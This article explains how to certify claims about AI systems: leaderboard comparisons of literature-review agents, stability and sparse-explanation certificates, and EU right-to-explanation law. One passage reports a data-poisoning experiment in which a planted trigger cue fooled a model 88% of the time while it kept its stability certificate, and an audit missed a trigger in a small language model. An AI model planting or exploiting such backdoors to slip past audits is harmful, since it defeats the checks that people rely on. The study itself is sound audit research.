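A claim can fail because there is too little data or because of a problem that more data wouldn't fix. In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues separate these cases for comparisons between AI agents that write literature reviews. Before looking at the scores, they set a limit on how much differences in the agents' working conditions may affect the comparison. If they can't show that the effect is within that limit, they refuse the comparison. Otherwise, they certify that one agent is better only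 if its lead exceeds the sampling error and the possible effect of the remaining differences combined. If the lead is smaller, the comparison is undecided.

Their example compares two writing programs, A and B. Program A scores 0.8 times the share of the required papers it receives, and B scores 0.5 times that share. A's search tool finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%, so A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.20. If both received half of the papers, A would score 0.40 and B would score 0.25. Testing both on more topics would only confirm the misleading ranking, because B would receive more papers every time.

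The distinction made a large difference. Among seven published systems, a conventional analysis found a winner in 14 of 21 pairings. Han and colleagues refused 11 of the 21, including seven of the 14 with a winner. The refused pairings included every one with the top-ranked system, which was the only system given the bibliography of the review it was supposed to reproduce.

The same labels are useful for explanation audits. Suppose a second lender has ten failures in 500 letters, compared with Tarn's four. If both audits used the same definition of failure and had the same access, the comparison is undecided. About 1,500 letters from each lender would usually settle it if the true rates match these estimates. If the second auditor could only read the letters, not rerun the procedure, the comparison should be refused, because that auditor would have missed failures that Tarn's could see.

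A claim about a single lender can also belong in the refused category. For example, no number of letters can establish that Tarn did not try other models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. An auditor who reports that claim as undecided invites Tarn to pay for a larger sample that won't help.

### Certificates for stability and for single explanations

Two proposals certify other properties. In August, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposed certifying a model's explanations separately from its predictions. In September, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) proved guarantees for sparse linear explanations, which give weights to only a few features.

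| | Stability certificate | Guarantee for a sparse linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How far a model's overall feature weights have moved from a reference | How much the model's output varies among similar inputs that the explanation treats alike |
| Main assumptions | Access to the model's internals, and new cases that resemble the calibration cases or differ to a limited degree | Yes-or-no features, queries to the model, and random neighbours drawn from a chosen distribution |
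| Sample size | No fixed number of instances. In one test, models trained on 2,400 examples met the limit and those trained on 1,200 did not | About 2.9 million queries for five features out of 100, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence |

Shakhovska and colleagues measure stability with

*S* = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀),

where φ lists the model's feature weights and φ₀ is the reference list. *S* is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions, and the certificate requires it to be at most 0.20. It also requires the model's prediction sets, which are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, to contain it at least 88% of the time.

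They base their case for a separate certificate on a proof. If a feature is always zero in the test data, two models that differ only in the weight they put on it make identical predictions on that data, so no measure of those predictions can distinguish them. In a demonstration, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once the feature became active.

They conclude that detecting this kind of fault requires access to the model's internals, which is true if the auditor sees only predictions on the test data. An auditor who can submit made-up inputs could instead set the feature to 1 and see the answer change. If the feature is a secret trigger phrase, though, the auditor would have to guess the phrase.

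A stable explanation can still be a bad one. In one experiment, attackers planted a rare cue in the training data of a model that predicted which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. At the strongest setting, adding the cue to other messages fooled the model 88% of the time. *S* had risen from 0.10 to 0.18, still within the limit of 0.20, and the prediction sets also met their target, so the model would have kept its certificate. In a test with a small language model, the explanations were too variable to meet the limit reliably, and an audit of ordinary inputs did not reveal a planted trigger.

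The measure also can't show that an explanation has become outdated for new cases. In the Telegram test, *S* stayed the same from January to May because the team calculated it from the model's weights, which don't change after training. Over the same months, the coverage of the prediction sets fell from 93% to about 82% for models trained on 2,400 messages.

Koriche and colleagues' guarantee applies to one explanation at a time. The explanation may use at most *k* features, and its weights must add up exactly to the model's output for the person concerned. When the model makes yes-or-no decisions, the relevance error is the share of similar inputs with the same weighted total that get a different decision. The team bounds it by the fidelity error, which is a quarter of the average squared gap between the explanation and the model over all similar inputs:

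relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

The parameter σ controls how closely the similar inputs resemble the original. With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2.

The sample size needed to estimate every such explanation's fidelity error to within ε, with an error probability of δ, is

*m* ≥ (*k* + 1)⁴/(4ε²) × (16 ln(2*d*) + ln(2/δ)),

where *d* is the number of available features and each weight lies between −1 and 1. This gives the 2.9 million queries in the table. Even then, an explanation with no measured error at σ = 2 gets a bound of only 1.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Koriche and colleagues call the constants conservative and found that far smaller samples worked in practice.

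The formula requires so many queries because it covers every possible sparse explanation at once. An auditor who receives a finished explanation needs to check only that one. The auditor can generate similar inputs, keep those with the same weighted total, and query the model on 59 of them. If all 59 get the same decision as the applicant, the relevance error is below 5% with 95% confidence. At σ = 2, at least 53% of generated inputs qualify, so finding 59 is easy.

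Both methods share the usual weakness of made-up inputs. The procedure flips each feature independently, so it can produce an applicant who earns over €65,000 but not over €40,000.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, EU law gives people a right to an explanation in two main places. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

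Under *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure and principles it used, so that people can understand which of their data played a part. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub notes in its summary of the case. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their personal data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests involved, according to MLex. So that authority or court may learn more about the procedure than the applicant does.

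A credit agency may still have these duties even if it leaves the final decision to the lender. The law firm Arthur Cox points to the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling, under which producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The other right, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, such as a lender, must provide it. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and that have legal effects or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

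Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Many summaries give a later date for high-risk AI because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the amended *Article 113* shows, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A lender could still argue that it has no high-risk system until the postponed sections apply, because they include the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

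Enforcement may also be uneven. In July, most member states were not on track to set up their supervisory authorities by the August deadline, according to *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (Data Protection Report, 2026).

Neither the GDPR's right to information, nor the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, nor Article 86 sets a sample size, a maximum failure rate or a confidence level for checking explanations. Technical standards for high-risk systems are still to come, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Those standards could include numbers, but they mainly concern the postponed obligations, not Article 86. For now, the parties choose the limit in a certificate. Meeting that limit doesn't discharge the legal duty, because the right belongs to each person. Tarn's certificate is compatible with nearly 400 failed letters, and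 the law has no exemption for them even if the other 19,600 are fine.
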